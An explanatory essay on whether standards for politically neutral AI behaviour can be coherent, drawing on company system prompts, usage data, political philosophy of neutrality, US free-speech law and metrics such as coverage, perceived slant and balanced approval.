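# Can standards for politically neutral AI behaviour be coherent?

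## What is being asked of AI models, and what "coherent" means here

Political neutrality in AI is the requirement that a language model treat all political positions alike. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. US federal purchasing rules call for neutrality in the models that agencies buy, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how they want their models to behave. These documents set out how a model should answer, for instance with equal effort for each side or without volunteering an opinion, and mostly leave open which political views are right.

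Some researchers doubt that any such rule can deliver what it promises. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls true political neutrality impossible in theory and in practice, but recommends ways to approximate it. To judge that claim, we need to know where a model's political behaviour comes from and what people are asking of it.

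### Where a chatbot's political behaviour comes from

Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. That text contains a lot of political argument, in unequal amounts and of unequal quality, and the model picks up its patterns. In a later phase, developers shape how the model answers people by scoring its responses and adjusting it so that the kinds that score well become more likely. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a version of this called character training, in which the company rewards responses that reflect a chosen set of values and traits. One of its principles is that Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour.

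Besides training a model, the company gives it a system prompt, a set of written instructions placed before every conversation. Anthropic publishes its prompts, in English, on documentation pages in several languages. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), in the version dated 9 November, has a long passage on politics. It requires the model to answer questions about politicians and parties with the same willingness, effort and tone for every side, with differences only where the facts differ. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September and for a different model, has the general passages on political argument and personal opinion but nothing specific on candidates or voting. A company can rewrite these instructions without retraining the model, so two models from one company may handle the same question under different rules.

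Outsiders see only part of these rules. In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about an instruction he could not find in the published prompt. According to Claude, Anthropic adds further blocks of text, including ones on memory, past chats and web search, depending on which features are switched on. Willison concluded that crucial portions remain unpublished, although this conclusion rests on Claude's own account of its instructions.

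A model's default response is what it says when nobody has instructed it to take or avoid a side. People using the Claude app rarely see a purely default response, because the system prompt tells the model to be cautious with opinions. A developer who connects to the model directly comes closer to seeing one. Refusals count as political behaviour as much as opinions do, since a model that drafts a speech for one party but declines to draft one for its rival has favoured a side without stating any view.

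Before release, developers test all this, and a grader, who may be a person or another model, scores the answers. In the tests Anthropic described in April 2026, a model that defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence would score poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Such scores depend on how even treatment is defined and how the grader applies that definition.

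### How many people ask

About half of US adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Politics makes up a small share of chatbot use, but that share rises around elections. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, published in October 2026. Of the US conversations, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. That is at most about 25 conversations, so the last figure is rough.

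Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (December 2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, roughly ten times the October share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. For judicial races and ballot measures, though, they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote. These contests get little news coverage, so voters presumably have fewer other sources to compare with a chatbot's answer.

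Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of data from April and May, puts politics at about half a percent of US conversations, compared with Anthropic's 5.75%. It finds that only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, and estimates that holding a primary raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%. Most of the tenfold gap probably comes from how each analysis defined "political". The half percent counts conversations whose main topic was politics and public records, whereas Anthropic's figure includes anything that touches on politics, policy or social issues. A neutrality rule also needs a definition of "political" to specify which conversations it covers. The October figures also depend on how Claude interprets conversations. They come from Anthropic Insights, a tool in which, according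 to Anthropic, Claude goes through sampled conversations and fills in the same questionnaire, written by researchers, for every conversation.

Political conversations matter even if they are a small share of AI use. According to the Free Systems analysis, Facebook executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw, but this did little to calm worries about the company's influence on elections. Half a percent of a very large number of conversations still includes many people learning about their government, and experiments have found that talking with a model can shift political views.

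### Three requests about abortion

The legality of abortion makes a good test case for neutrality rules. Nearly everyone knows the main positions, and the disagreement is largely moral, so no new statistic is likely to end it. In the United States the two big parties also divide over it, which ties the moral question to a vote. Suppose that people put these requests to a chatbot:

1. "Should abortion be legal?"
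2. "Write the strongest case for banning it", and, from someone else, "Write the strongest case for keeping it legal".
3. "Given what you know about me, whom should I vote for?"

The opening question is a request for a verdict. Under its November prompt, Claude Opus 5 can decline to share a personal opinion on a currently contested topic and instead give a fair overview of the existing positions. It can also refuse a demand for a one-word answer.

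The two essay requests are mirrored requests, also called paired prompts, which share a topic and differ only in the side they favour. Each essay should be one-sided, since the user asked for that. Bias therefore shows only when someone compares the two answers and finds that one is longer, better argued or missing. Anthropic instructs the model to write the best case that a position's defenders would make, to attribute it to them, and to end with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes. It allows refusals only for very extreme positions.

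The voting question involves personalization, or changing answers based on what the system knows about the user. Under the November prompt, Claude should help as fully as it can, organize its discussion of each race around the priorities the user has described, and leave the final choice to the user. It may name a candidate who fits the user's views, but it may not name a party, fill out a ballot, or assume someone's vote from their party or ideology.

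NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported on voters who have a chatbot research their ballot and even decide for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a voter named Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options in the Los Angeles primary. She wanted above all to stop the Republican candidate for mayor, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. This can be described as taking sides in an election or as helping a voter pursue her own aim. Both descriptions fit the facts, and which one matters depends on the standard applied.

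### Rules about process

A process standard is a rule about how a model handles political requests, such as "Give the case for a ban on abortion and the case for legality the same care." A rule about conclusions requires the model to give a particular answer, such as that abortion should be legal up to a certain week. A rule about effects concerns what happens to people afterwards. For example, it might require that conversations with the model leave public support for a ban unchanged.

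Process standards are attractive because a company can adopt one without announcing a position on abortion, and can check compliance by reading transcripts. A rule about effects would require measuring the opinions of many users before and after they use the model, with a comparison group. Stanford HAI similarly observes that judging neutrality by the intent or impact of an action is difficult because both are hard to measure.

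Even so, applying a process standard requires judgments about substance. Anthropic's prompt has Claude state "settled facts and broad consensus plainly" and add no verdict on what is "genuinely contested". This rule leaves whoever trains the model, or the model itself, to decide whether the legality of abortion is contested and which medical claims about abortion are settled.

Four criteria cover most of what companies, governments and researchers propose:

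- Balance means giving opposing sides of a question fair weight in an answer, measured by coverage, by perceived slant or by the approval of each side.
- Refusal symmetry means declining mirrored requests equally often, whichever side they favour.
- Exposure diversity is the range of views and sources that a person actually meets, through one answer, over time or across several models.
- Respect for user autonomy means protecting a person's ability to form and act on their own political judgment, free of hidden or unwanted influence.

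The last of these has recently become more prominent in company documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI rebuilt the framework around five values, including human agency, according to its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The same revision has models use past conversations and stored memories to understand what a person intends and prefers. These two aims are compatible for most tasks, but less obviously so for the voting question, because the more the system knows about a person, the closer its help comes to making the choice for them.

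### Three questions in one

People who call neutrality standards incoherent may mean that a criterion has no clear definition, that no model could meet all the criteria at once, or that nobody could justify the criteria without taking a political side. Each complaint calls for different evidence.

We can state the difference exactly by treating a model's behaviour as a policy π, a function that takes a request, r, and what the system knows about the user, u, and returns a response, π(r, u). (Real models can answer the same request differently each time, so strictly the function returns probabilities over responses.) Each criterion defines a set of acceptable policies: B for balance, R for refusal symmetry, E for exposure diversity and A for autonomy.

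A criterion is well defined if, for any policy, there is an answer to whether the policy meets it, or how far it falls short. If fair weight on abortion means equal space for each position, the criterion is not well defined until someone specifies the list of positions. With two positions, "ban" and "legal", each gets half the page, but if the list is a total ban, a ban with exceptions, a limit at some week of pregnancy and no limit at all, each gets a quarter.

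A model can meet all the criteria at once only if some policy lies in B, R, E and A together. Some overlaps are easy to achieve but useless. For example, a model that refuses every political request has perfect refusal symmetry, since it declines both abortion essays every time. Whether the criteria overlap is therefore interesting only if the policy must also be of some help to the people asking.

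Justification concerns the reasons for drawing the boundaries of the sets where they are, which cannot be found by examining the sets themselves. Someone who regards abortion as the killing of a child and someone who regards access to it as a basic right may object equally strongly to a chatbot that presents its legality as an open question. The company can reply that it has taken neither side, but it has still relied on a view that both of them reject, that a model should lay out several positions on abortion.

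A standard can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A rule that every answer on abortion must give exactly 200 words to the position of each of the two largest parties is clear, and a model could easily follow it. But supporters of smaller parties, and anyone whose view matches neither platform, would ask why those two positions get all the space. By contrast, hardly anyone opposes respect for autonomy, but it is hard to say what it forbids.

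The Stanford brief argues that political neutrality is impossible because what seems neutral to one person may seem biased to another, and because moderate opinions are themselves political positions, so the middle of the spectrum is not a neutral point. It adds that developers make countless decisions about data and responses, each of which can introduce bias. Most of these points concern justification, and some, along with the remark about measuring intent and impact, concern definition. None shows that the four criteria contradict one another. The brief also borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, which allows it to treat neutrality as something that can be approximated even if it can't be fully achieved. If Raz is right, none of the three questions has a simple yes or no answer. A definition can be precise enough for some purposes and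 too loose for others, a model can come closer to or further from meeting all four criteria, and a justification can persuade more or fewer of the people who disagree about abortion.

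## Neutral in procedure, in aim or in effect

Philosophers had much of this argument about the state decades before chatbots existed. From the 1970s, many liberal philosophers held that a government should be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, meaning their ideas of what makes a life worth living, such as religious devotion or travel. Critics replied that no government could do this. The dispute produced several definitions of neutrality, and a policy can satisfy one while failing another.

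These philosophers wanted to restrict the state's reasons for its laws, or the way it treats people who live by different ideals. They did not ask it to be neutral about every political question. A legislature has to permit or forbid abortion at each stage of pregnancy. A chatbot passes no laws, so it can leave the legality of abortion open, and to that extent neutrality is easier for a model than for a state.

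### Procedure, aim and effect

The philosopher John Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, draws on a distinction from his *Political Liberalism* (1993) between neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. A procedure is neutral in his sense if people can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to neutral values such as impartiality and consistency. A process standard need not be neutral in this sense, since a company can adopt one for any reason. Rawls says that his own theory is not procedurally neutral, since its principles of justice express much more than procedural values.

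Suppose a company tells its model to treat the two abortion essays alike. Consistency supports that rule, but the model could follow it by writing both essays or by refusing both. The company needs a further reason to choose between these options, such as that people are better off hearing strong arguments from each side. That is a moral value, so a rule that rests on it is not procedurally neutral. Anyone checking for procedural neutrality would have to study the company's reasons, which the transcripts don't contain.

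Neutrality of aim is a weaker standard, under which the state must do nothing intended to favour a particular comprehensive doctrine, Rawls's term for a religious, moral or philosophical outlook that covers much of life. For a chatbot, this means the company must not design answers to move people towards or away from supporting a ban on abortion. Transcripts are weak evidence of the company's aim, because a tilt can come from the training data without anyone intending it, and a company that did want to sway users could do so subtly. An outsider would need internal documents or testimony from staff.

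Neutrality of effect would require institutions to leave every outlook with the same prospects. Rawls calls this impracticable, because any workable set of institutions encourages some ways of life and discourages others. For example, a religion that can survive only by controlling the state will die out in a free society. Even modest measures have such effects. If schools teach children that leaving their faith is not a crime, some will later adopt a more individualistic outlook, although nobody intended this. Rawls accepts such losses, often with regret, and asks whether the conditions that produce them are unjust to the people who hold the losing views.

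*Embracing Contradiction* (Gordon Dai and Xiao, 2025) goes further. It defines a set of yes-or-no measures of one concept as inconsistent if no model can satisfy all of them, trivial cases aside, and gives political neutrality in Rawls's three senses as an example. But if neutrality of effect is unattainable by itself, any set that includes it is inconsistent by this definition, whether or not procedure, aim and effect conflict with one another. A company could drop the requirement of neutral effects and still try to meet the other two.

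### Reasons and consequences

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka (1989) drew a simpler distinction between neutrality of justification and neutrality of consequences. In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, he was answering critics who said that the liberal state is biased towards individualistic ways of life. The distinction matters for that complaint because an unequal outcome counts against neutrality of consequences but does not show that the state acted for a biased reason.

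In *Liberal Neutrality*, the Princeton political theorist Alan Patten defines both ideas. A state violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception of the good. It violates neutrality of effects when a policy makes one conception more or less successful, relative to an appropriate baseline, and the state does nothing to offset this for the rivals. A baseline is the point of comparison from which a departure counts as bias. Success can mean how many people hold a view (popularity) or how easily they can live by it (realizability).

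To meet the effects test on abortion, a company would have to find out whether using its chatbot changes how many people support a ban and whether it makes campaigning easier for one side. A randomized experiment could answer the first question for one group of users over some weeks. An experiment covering a whole country for years would be hard to run, and the company would still have to decide whether to compare its users with people who used a search engine, asked a friend or looked nothing up. If an accurate account of fetal development made some readers more favourable to a ban, the company would have to push them back to offset the effect, and many users would call that manipulation.

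Patten thinks that this test rules out too much. Following Kymlicka, he points out that even basic liberties have unequal effects, since dull and unpopular ways of life lose followers once people are free to leave them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, neutralists generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, though Steven Wall has argued that they do so too quickly. Collis Tahzib (2019) treats consequences as one dimension of neutrality, alongside justification and intention.

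Neutrality of justification has the opposite fault of permitting too much. Patten gives the example of legislators who establish the majority religion because they expect this to make the state look more legitimate. They have no view on whether the religion is true, so their reason passes the test, yet most people would call an official church plain favouritism. Similarly, an AI company might have its model write the essay for legal abortion but refuse the one for a ban because managers expect the second to bring bad publicity. The managers have made no judgment about abortion, but a user who wants the refused essay still has good reason to complain.

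Justifications are also hard to check. Outsiders can read the reasons a company publishes but cannot see whether the company acted on them. Patten allows for a version that requires only that suitable reasons *could* support the policy. Outsiders can test that by argument alone, but it is easier to satisfy, since someone skilled in argument can find a respectable reason for almost any policy.

### Raz's doubts

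Joseph Raz used a stricter definition in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which the philosopher Noriaki Iwasa quotes and defends in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010). On this definition, people are neutral only if they can affect how the parties fare, help or hinder them equally, and do so because the effect is equal. A model that merely happened to help both sides of the abortion debate equally would not meet it. Raz applies neutrality both to people's chances of living by the ideal they already have and to the likelihood that they will adopt one ideal over another. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski considers the first requirement realistic and the second unnecessary. For a chatbot, the first concerns committed campaigners, and the second adds people who haven't made up their minds.

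Iwasa credits Raz with two arguments that such neutrality is unattainable. The first uses the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no dealings with either country, but suppose it could have supplied both with something that only one of them lacked. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay harmed the country with the shortage by staying out. But if it had begun deliveries after the fighting started, most people would have said that it had given up its neutrality. The second argument generalizes this. Whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline, different baselines lead to conflicting conclusions, and there is no rational reason to prefer one over the rest. The wording Iwasa quotes for this second argument could also be Raz reporting other people's claim.

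The same puzzle arises in a referendum on abortion in which one campaign employs speechwriters and the other relies on volunteers. A chatbot that refuses to write for either leaves the richer campaign ahead, while one that writes for both helps the volunteers more, because they had less to begin with. Raz discusses Alan Montefiore's similar case of a father who stays out of a quarrel between his children and so lets the stronger one win. He concludes that the father may be neutral and still unfair.

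Sadurski replies that the baseline is what the parties rationally expect. Neither country had counted on Uruguay, so Uruguay hindered nobody by doing nothing. Iwasa rightly answers that expectations vary with people's assumptions, but a company can largely settle what its users expect by publishing what its model will write. If it says that the model drafts persuasive essays on request, then refusing one side hinders that side. The baseline argument shows that anyone who claims neutrality has to name a point of comparison, but not that every point of comparison is equally reasonable.

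Raz also worries about how much neutrality has to cover. Narrow neutrality applies only to things the parties want because of their conflict, such as weapons, while comprehensive neutrality applies to everything that bears on the conflict, including food. Raz thinks a dispute over how to live is comprehensive, because every part of life bears on it. Sadurski holds that many disputes are more limited, and a referendum campaign seems closer to that kind. A company could check that its model writes speeches equally well for both campaigns, but it could hardly check whether help with spreadsheets or translation gives one campaign a slight advantage.

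Iwasa adds an arithmetical argument. If one citizen wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, the state can supply 1 and be equally far from both. Once a third citizen wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa says that the state could then approach neutrality only by supplying an absurd amount such as 1,000. But this is true only if the distances are compared by ratio. If they are compared by difference, 1,000 is less neutral than 1, because the distances at 1,000 are 1,004, 994 and 999, which differ by up to 10, while those at 1 are 5, 5 and 0, which differ by up to 5. The argument also assumes that the state must supply a single amount. A chatbot asked about abortion can describe a total ban, a limit at twelve weeks and no limit at all in one answer, so the argument applies much less to a model that sets out positions than to one that gives a verdict.

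Iwasa takes Raz to show that neutrality cannot even be approximated, which is hard to square with Raz's remark that neutrality comes in degrees.

### Equal treatment

Patten proposes a further definition, neutrality of treatment, to avoid the faults of the others. It requires the state's policies to be equally accommodating of rival conceptions of the good, whatever the outcome. What the state puts in for each is compared, as when a philanthropist gives two projects equal sums without trying to make them equally successful. A state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25% treats the two ways of life unequally, even if neither loses any followers because of the tax. If a town opens a field to every team sport, it treats softball and cricket players alike, even if there are too few cricketers for a game.

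For the abortion essays, equal treatment means the same willingness to write, the same care and similar caveats. Companies mostly ask for this in their own rules, and outsiders can test it with mirrored requests. But it is hard to measure what the model puts into each essay. Patten admits that his definition becomes neutrality of effects if two policies can be compared only by their results. A grader who asks which essay is more persuasive is already measuring a result. Word counts and refusal rates avoid this problem, but a long, weak essay would pass a test based on them.

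Patten describes several ways for a state to treat people equally, and each has a counterpart for a chatbot:

- The state can stay out and apply only general rules, as it does in separating church from state. A chatbot could decline to write campaign material for anyone.
- It can provide things that nearly everyone values, such as fire services. A chatbot could explain how to register to vote, or how a bill becomes law.
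- It can support each group in its own way, with a skateboard park for some and squash courts for others. A chatbot could write the best essay for a ban and the best one for legality.

Patten derives neutrality from a liberal value, that people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the life they want, and he does not claim that this basis is itself neutral. He treats neutrality as a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh, and he withholds it from outlooks hostile to other people's self-determination. That exception is hard to apply to abortion. Many supporters of legal abortion believe that a ban denies women control of their own lives, while many opponents believe that abortion destroys a person who would have had a life to control. Each side could use Patten's exception to argue that the other has no claim to equal treatment, and nobody can settle which is right without first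 deciding who counts as a person.

### Viewpoint neutrality in American law

American courts have turned a similar idea into rules. Under the First Amendment, a content rule restricts speech because of its subject, and a viewpoint rule restricts it because of the side it takes. "No political advertisements on city buses" is a content rule, and "no advertisements against abortion" is a viewpoint rule. Courts are suspicious of content rules in parks and streets but accept many in more limited settings. In *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974), the Supreme Court let a city keep all political advertising off its public transport. Courts almost never uphold viewpoint rules, even in limited settings. By analogy, a chatbot that refuses every request about abortion follows a content rule, and one that will write an essay for legal abortion but not one against it follows a viewpoint rule.

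The line between subject and viewpoint is not always clear. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), a public university paid the printing costs of student publications but refused to pay for a Christian magazine. Five justices called this viewpoint discrimination, because the magazine discussed ordinary topics from a religious angle. The four dissenters thought the university had excluded religion as a subject, for believers and atheists alike. People could disagree in the same way if a company told its model to leave religious arguments out of political essays. On abortion, that rule would restrict the case for a ban more than the case against one.

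Unequal effects do not by themselves make a law viewpoint-based. *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) concerned a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics. The law mainly affected opponents of abortion who wanted to speak to women on their way in. The Court still held that it was neutral in content and viewpoint, but struck it down because it restricted more speech than necessary. Like Rawls, the judges set aside neutrality of effect, and they relied largely on what the law's text singled out and the state's reasons for it.

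### From states to companies

The philosophers' theories and the First Amendment both concern governments. Rawls says political power needs rules of its own because people normally enter a political society by birth and leave it only by death, and because the state enforces its decisions by coercion. He contrasts this with associations such as churches, whose authority people can accept or reject freely. Patten similarly says that the government's reason to be neutral does not apply in the same way to individuals. An AI company resembles a church or a newspaper more than a state, because people can stop using its app and it can't fine them for disagreeing.

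Patten's main argument also depends on coercion. He imagines a town that builds an expensive lacrosse facility with general taxes and provides nothing comparable for anyone else. This is unfair because residents who don't care for lacrosse must pay for other people's hobby and have less left for their own. But a company whose chatbot argues better for one side of the abortion debate does not take money from the other side by force.

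The case for applying the doctrine to companies anyway is that a handful of them make the most widely used models, and a single set of instructions shapes each model's conversations with all its users, some of whom may change their political views as a result. Rawls gives this concern some support. He describes the public political forum as having limited space, so that people with greater means can combine to exclude those with less. From this he derives a duty for institutions to give citizens a fair chance of political influence, but he does not ask every speaker to be neutral. The same reasoning could justify keeping many competing suppliers in the market, each free to have its own slant.

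That alternative works only if users can choose between chatbots with different political leanings. The analogy with newspapers is weaker here, because readers can usually tell a newspaper's leaning, but someone who asks a chatbot for one abortion essay never sees the essay it would have written for the other side, and so has no reason to switch. Published tests with mirrored requests would help users make a more informed choice.

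Speech rights limit what a government may do to require political neutrality. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that Florida could not make newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized, despite the argument that a few owners controlled most newspapers. Five years earlier, in *Red Lion v. FCC*, it had let the government require balance from broadcasters because there were too few frequencies for everyone. Chatbots have no comparable physical limit. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that a state may not override a social media platform's choices about what to display in order to improve the balance of views. It is less clear whether a chatbot's output counts as its maker's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that the output of the company's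 chatbots was speech at all.

Such rights restrict what the government can compel but leave companies free to adopt neutrality themselves. A company that advertises equal treatment gives its users reason to expect it, even if the doctrine developed for states does not apply to companies.

The doctrine carries over most easily when a public body uses the model. Someone who asks a government office's chatbot about abortion did not choose the supplier, may have nowhere else to go and, as a taxpayer, helped pay for it. If the chatbot favours one side, people on the other side can object on the same grounds as the residents who paid for the lacrosse facility.

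## Balance: equal coverage, perceived slant and equal approval

Balance is a property of a single answer, such as a chatbot's reply to "Should abortion be legal?", whereas tests with mirrored requests compare two answers. People who ask for balance may want each side to get enough space, readers to see no tilt, or both sides to approve of the answer. An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another, so a company that promises balance needs to say which one it means.

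### How much space each side gets

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* lists "asymmetric coverage" as a form of bias. An answer has this fault if it stresses one perspective or omits others when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user did not ask for a one-sided explanation. The definition does not specify how much space each viewpoint should get. Coverage could be equal, or it could be proportional to each viewpoint's public support or to the evidence for it.

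Suppose that 70% of adults in a country think abortion should be legal in most cases, 30% think it should be illegal in most cases, and a chatbot has 200 words for its answer. Equal coverage gives each side 100 words. Proportional coverage gives supporters of legal abortion 140 words and opponents 60. Opponents could complain that 60 words are too few to make their case, while supporters could complain that an even split makes a minority view look as common as their own. With two positions, the gap between the rules grows as public opinion becomes less evenly divided, and the rules agree only when every position has the same number of supporters.

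Proportional coverage also requires a choice of population. If opponents make up 55% of one province in that country, they get 60 words by the national figures and 110 by the provincial ones. Weighting by evidence avoids this problem and suits factual questions, such as how often a medical procedure causes complications. If nearly all studies agree while the public splits 70/30, dividing space by public support would create false balance, the mistaken impression that experts are divided. But weighting by evidence cannot be applied to the moral part of the abortion question, which studies cannot settle.

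From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, and it stayed in force for almost 40 years. *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, recounts critics' complaint that networks avoided contentious subjects for fear of having to give airtime to anyone who wanted it. A chatbot company could react in the same way, because leaving abortion out of a model's answers gives both sides equal space.

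The easiest way to measure coverage is to check whether each side appears. Schaul (2026) did this for The Washington Post in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* He put more than two dozen political questions to several models, limited each answer to 30 words, and marked whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%.

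The newspaper's 30-word limit left little room to argue both sides. A writer on the forum LessWrong repeated the test with fewer restrictions, and *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* reports that the share of GPT-5.5's answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the newspaper's instructions. It fell to 15.8% when the writer also dropped questions built around a fringe position, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. For Claude, the same steps cut the share from 38% to zero. The newspaper's figures show how the models answer under tight limits and are a poor guide to their usual coverage.

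The LessWrong writer also had two AI models rescore the answers for preference. GPT-5.5 gave no substantive right-leaning arguments in only 21.1% of its answers, but 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left. If a model explains the case for banning abortion and the case for keeping it legal in equal detail, then recommends one of them, its answer passes a coverage test, but many readers would call it slanted.

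### The tilt that readers see

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, with Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, measured slant by asking readers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, in pairs and without the models' names. They asked which answer was more biased, whether both or neither were, and in which direction, according to Grimmer in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations in all.

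*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Respondents saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. They saw the second-strongest left-leaning slant in the models of Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises unbiased answers. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

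One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition on the ground that an execution allows no second chance, and it did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters saw that answer as left-leaning, but saw no slant in a Google answer that gave strong arguments for both sides. In this case, the answer with more balanced coverage was also the one raters saw as less slanted.

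*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes the hostile media effect, in which people see even careful, balanced reporting on a heated topic as biased. People with strong views typically see the bias as running against their own side. If this effect fully explained the ratings, Democrats would have seen a slant to the right. They mostly saw a slant to the left, though a smaller one than Republicans saw, so the ratings probably reflect something in the answers as well as the raters' loyalties.

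An average rating can still hide disagreement. On a scale from −1 (strongly left-leaning) to +1 (strongly right-leaning), an answer on abortion averages 0 if every reader rates it 0. It also averages 0 if half the readers are Republicans who rate it −0.4 and half are Democrats who rate it +0.4, although every reader then sees a bias against their own side. If the sample is instead 60% Republican and 40% Democratic, the average becomes −0.08, and the same answer appears to lean left. Anyone who reports perceived slant as one number should therefore also report it for each group.

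The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. Readers, especially Republicans, then saw less slant, and readers also rated the answers as better and said they were more likely to use the model. The new answers contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". Part of the improvement may come from a cautious tone rather than a fairer choice of arguments, but the instruction changed both, so it is hard to tell how much.

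Rankings also change as companies release new models. In a later run on models released by late summer 2025, Hall and his colleagues found that people saw xAI's Grok as the most left-leaning of the major models. Hall also reports that language models often disagree with people about which answers are slanted, so the ratings still need human readers, at least for now.

An answer can also be free of slant without being useful. A refusal to discuss abortion, or a vague paragraph that explains nothing, may favour neither side. Someone who wants answers to be useful as well as even-handed needs a measure that also rises as answers become more useful.

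### Approval from both sides

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a measure called maximum equal approval in a 2025 essay. By this measure, a model should answer a question on a controversial topic so that as many people as possible on each side would say the answer fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage on each side. He took the idea from Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Wikipedia's editors try to write articles that the main parties to a dispute accept as accurate accounts of their views, even while they still disagree with one another.

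*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Let x be a request and y a possible response. The approval scores s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) measure how much each of two opposing groups approves of the response. In the paper's survey, a score is the group's average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

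A response lies on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other response would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral response y* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the groups:

y* = the y in P(x) that minimizes |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose that a company tests four answers to "Should abortion be legal?" and gets these scores, which are invented:

| Answer | Supporters of legal abortion | Opponents | Gap |
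|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for legality | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Argues for a ban | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Gives the case for each | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Declines to discuss it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but it is not on the frontier, because both groups prefer the answer that gives both cases. The other three answers are on the frontier, since switching from any of them to another makes one group less satisfied. Of these three, the answer that gives both cases has the smallest gap, so it is the neutral one.

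A company could also measure imbalance by the ratio of the scores, or choose the answer with the highest approval from whichever group likes it less. In theory, all three methods select the same point on the frontier, where the two groups' scores are equal. Stray and colleagues expect the frontier to be close to a continuous curve, because an answer can be reworded in countless ways. Along that curve, one group's approval falls as the other's rises, so the scores are equal at exactly one point if each side has some answer it likes better than the other side does.

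When only a few answers have been tested, the measures can disagree. For example, one answer might score 0.64 and 0.60 with the two groups, and another 0.61 and 0.70. The rule based on the gap selects the first, whose gap is 0.04 rather than 0.09, and someone who cares mainly about equality would choose it too. But the second answer's lower score is slightly better (0.61 against 0.60) and its higher score is better as well (0.70 against 0.64), so someone who cares about how well each side is served would choose the second.

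Equal approval does not fix the space for each side in advance. If a fourth paragraph of arguments for banning abortion pleases opponents of abortion a little and annoys supporters a lot, the definition can count against adding it. By contrast, a score that counts the perspectives in an answer never falls when the answer gets longer. Equal approval also divides people by their position on the issue at hand, so it does not measure whether an answer helps Democrats or Republicans. That seems sensible, because most people in the 2026 survey gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers on the four issues they saw.

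It also treats the groups alike whatever their size. In the country that splits 70/30 on abortion, the approval rate of the 30% counts as much as that of the 70%, so each opponent has more than twice the influence of each supporter. Stray and colleagues see this as protecting minorities, but they also allow for a version in which approval is proportional to each group's size. The choice between equal and proportional treatment therefore arises for approval as it did for words.

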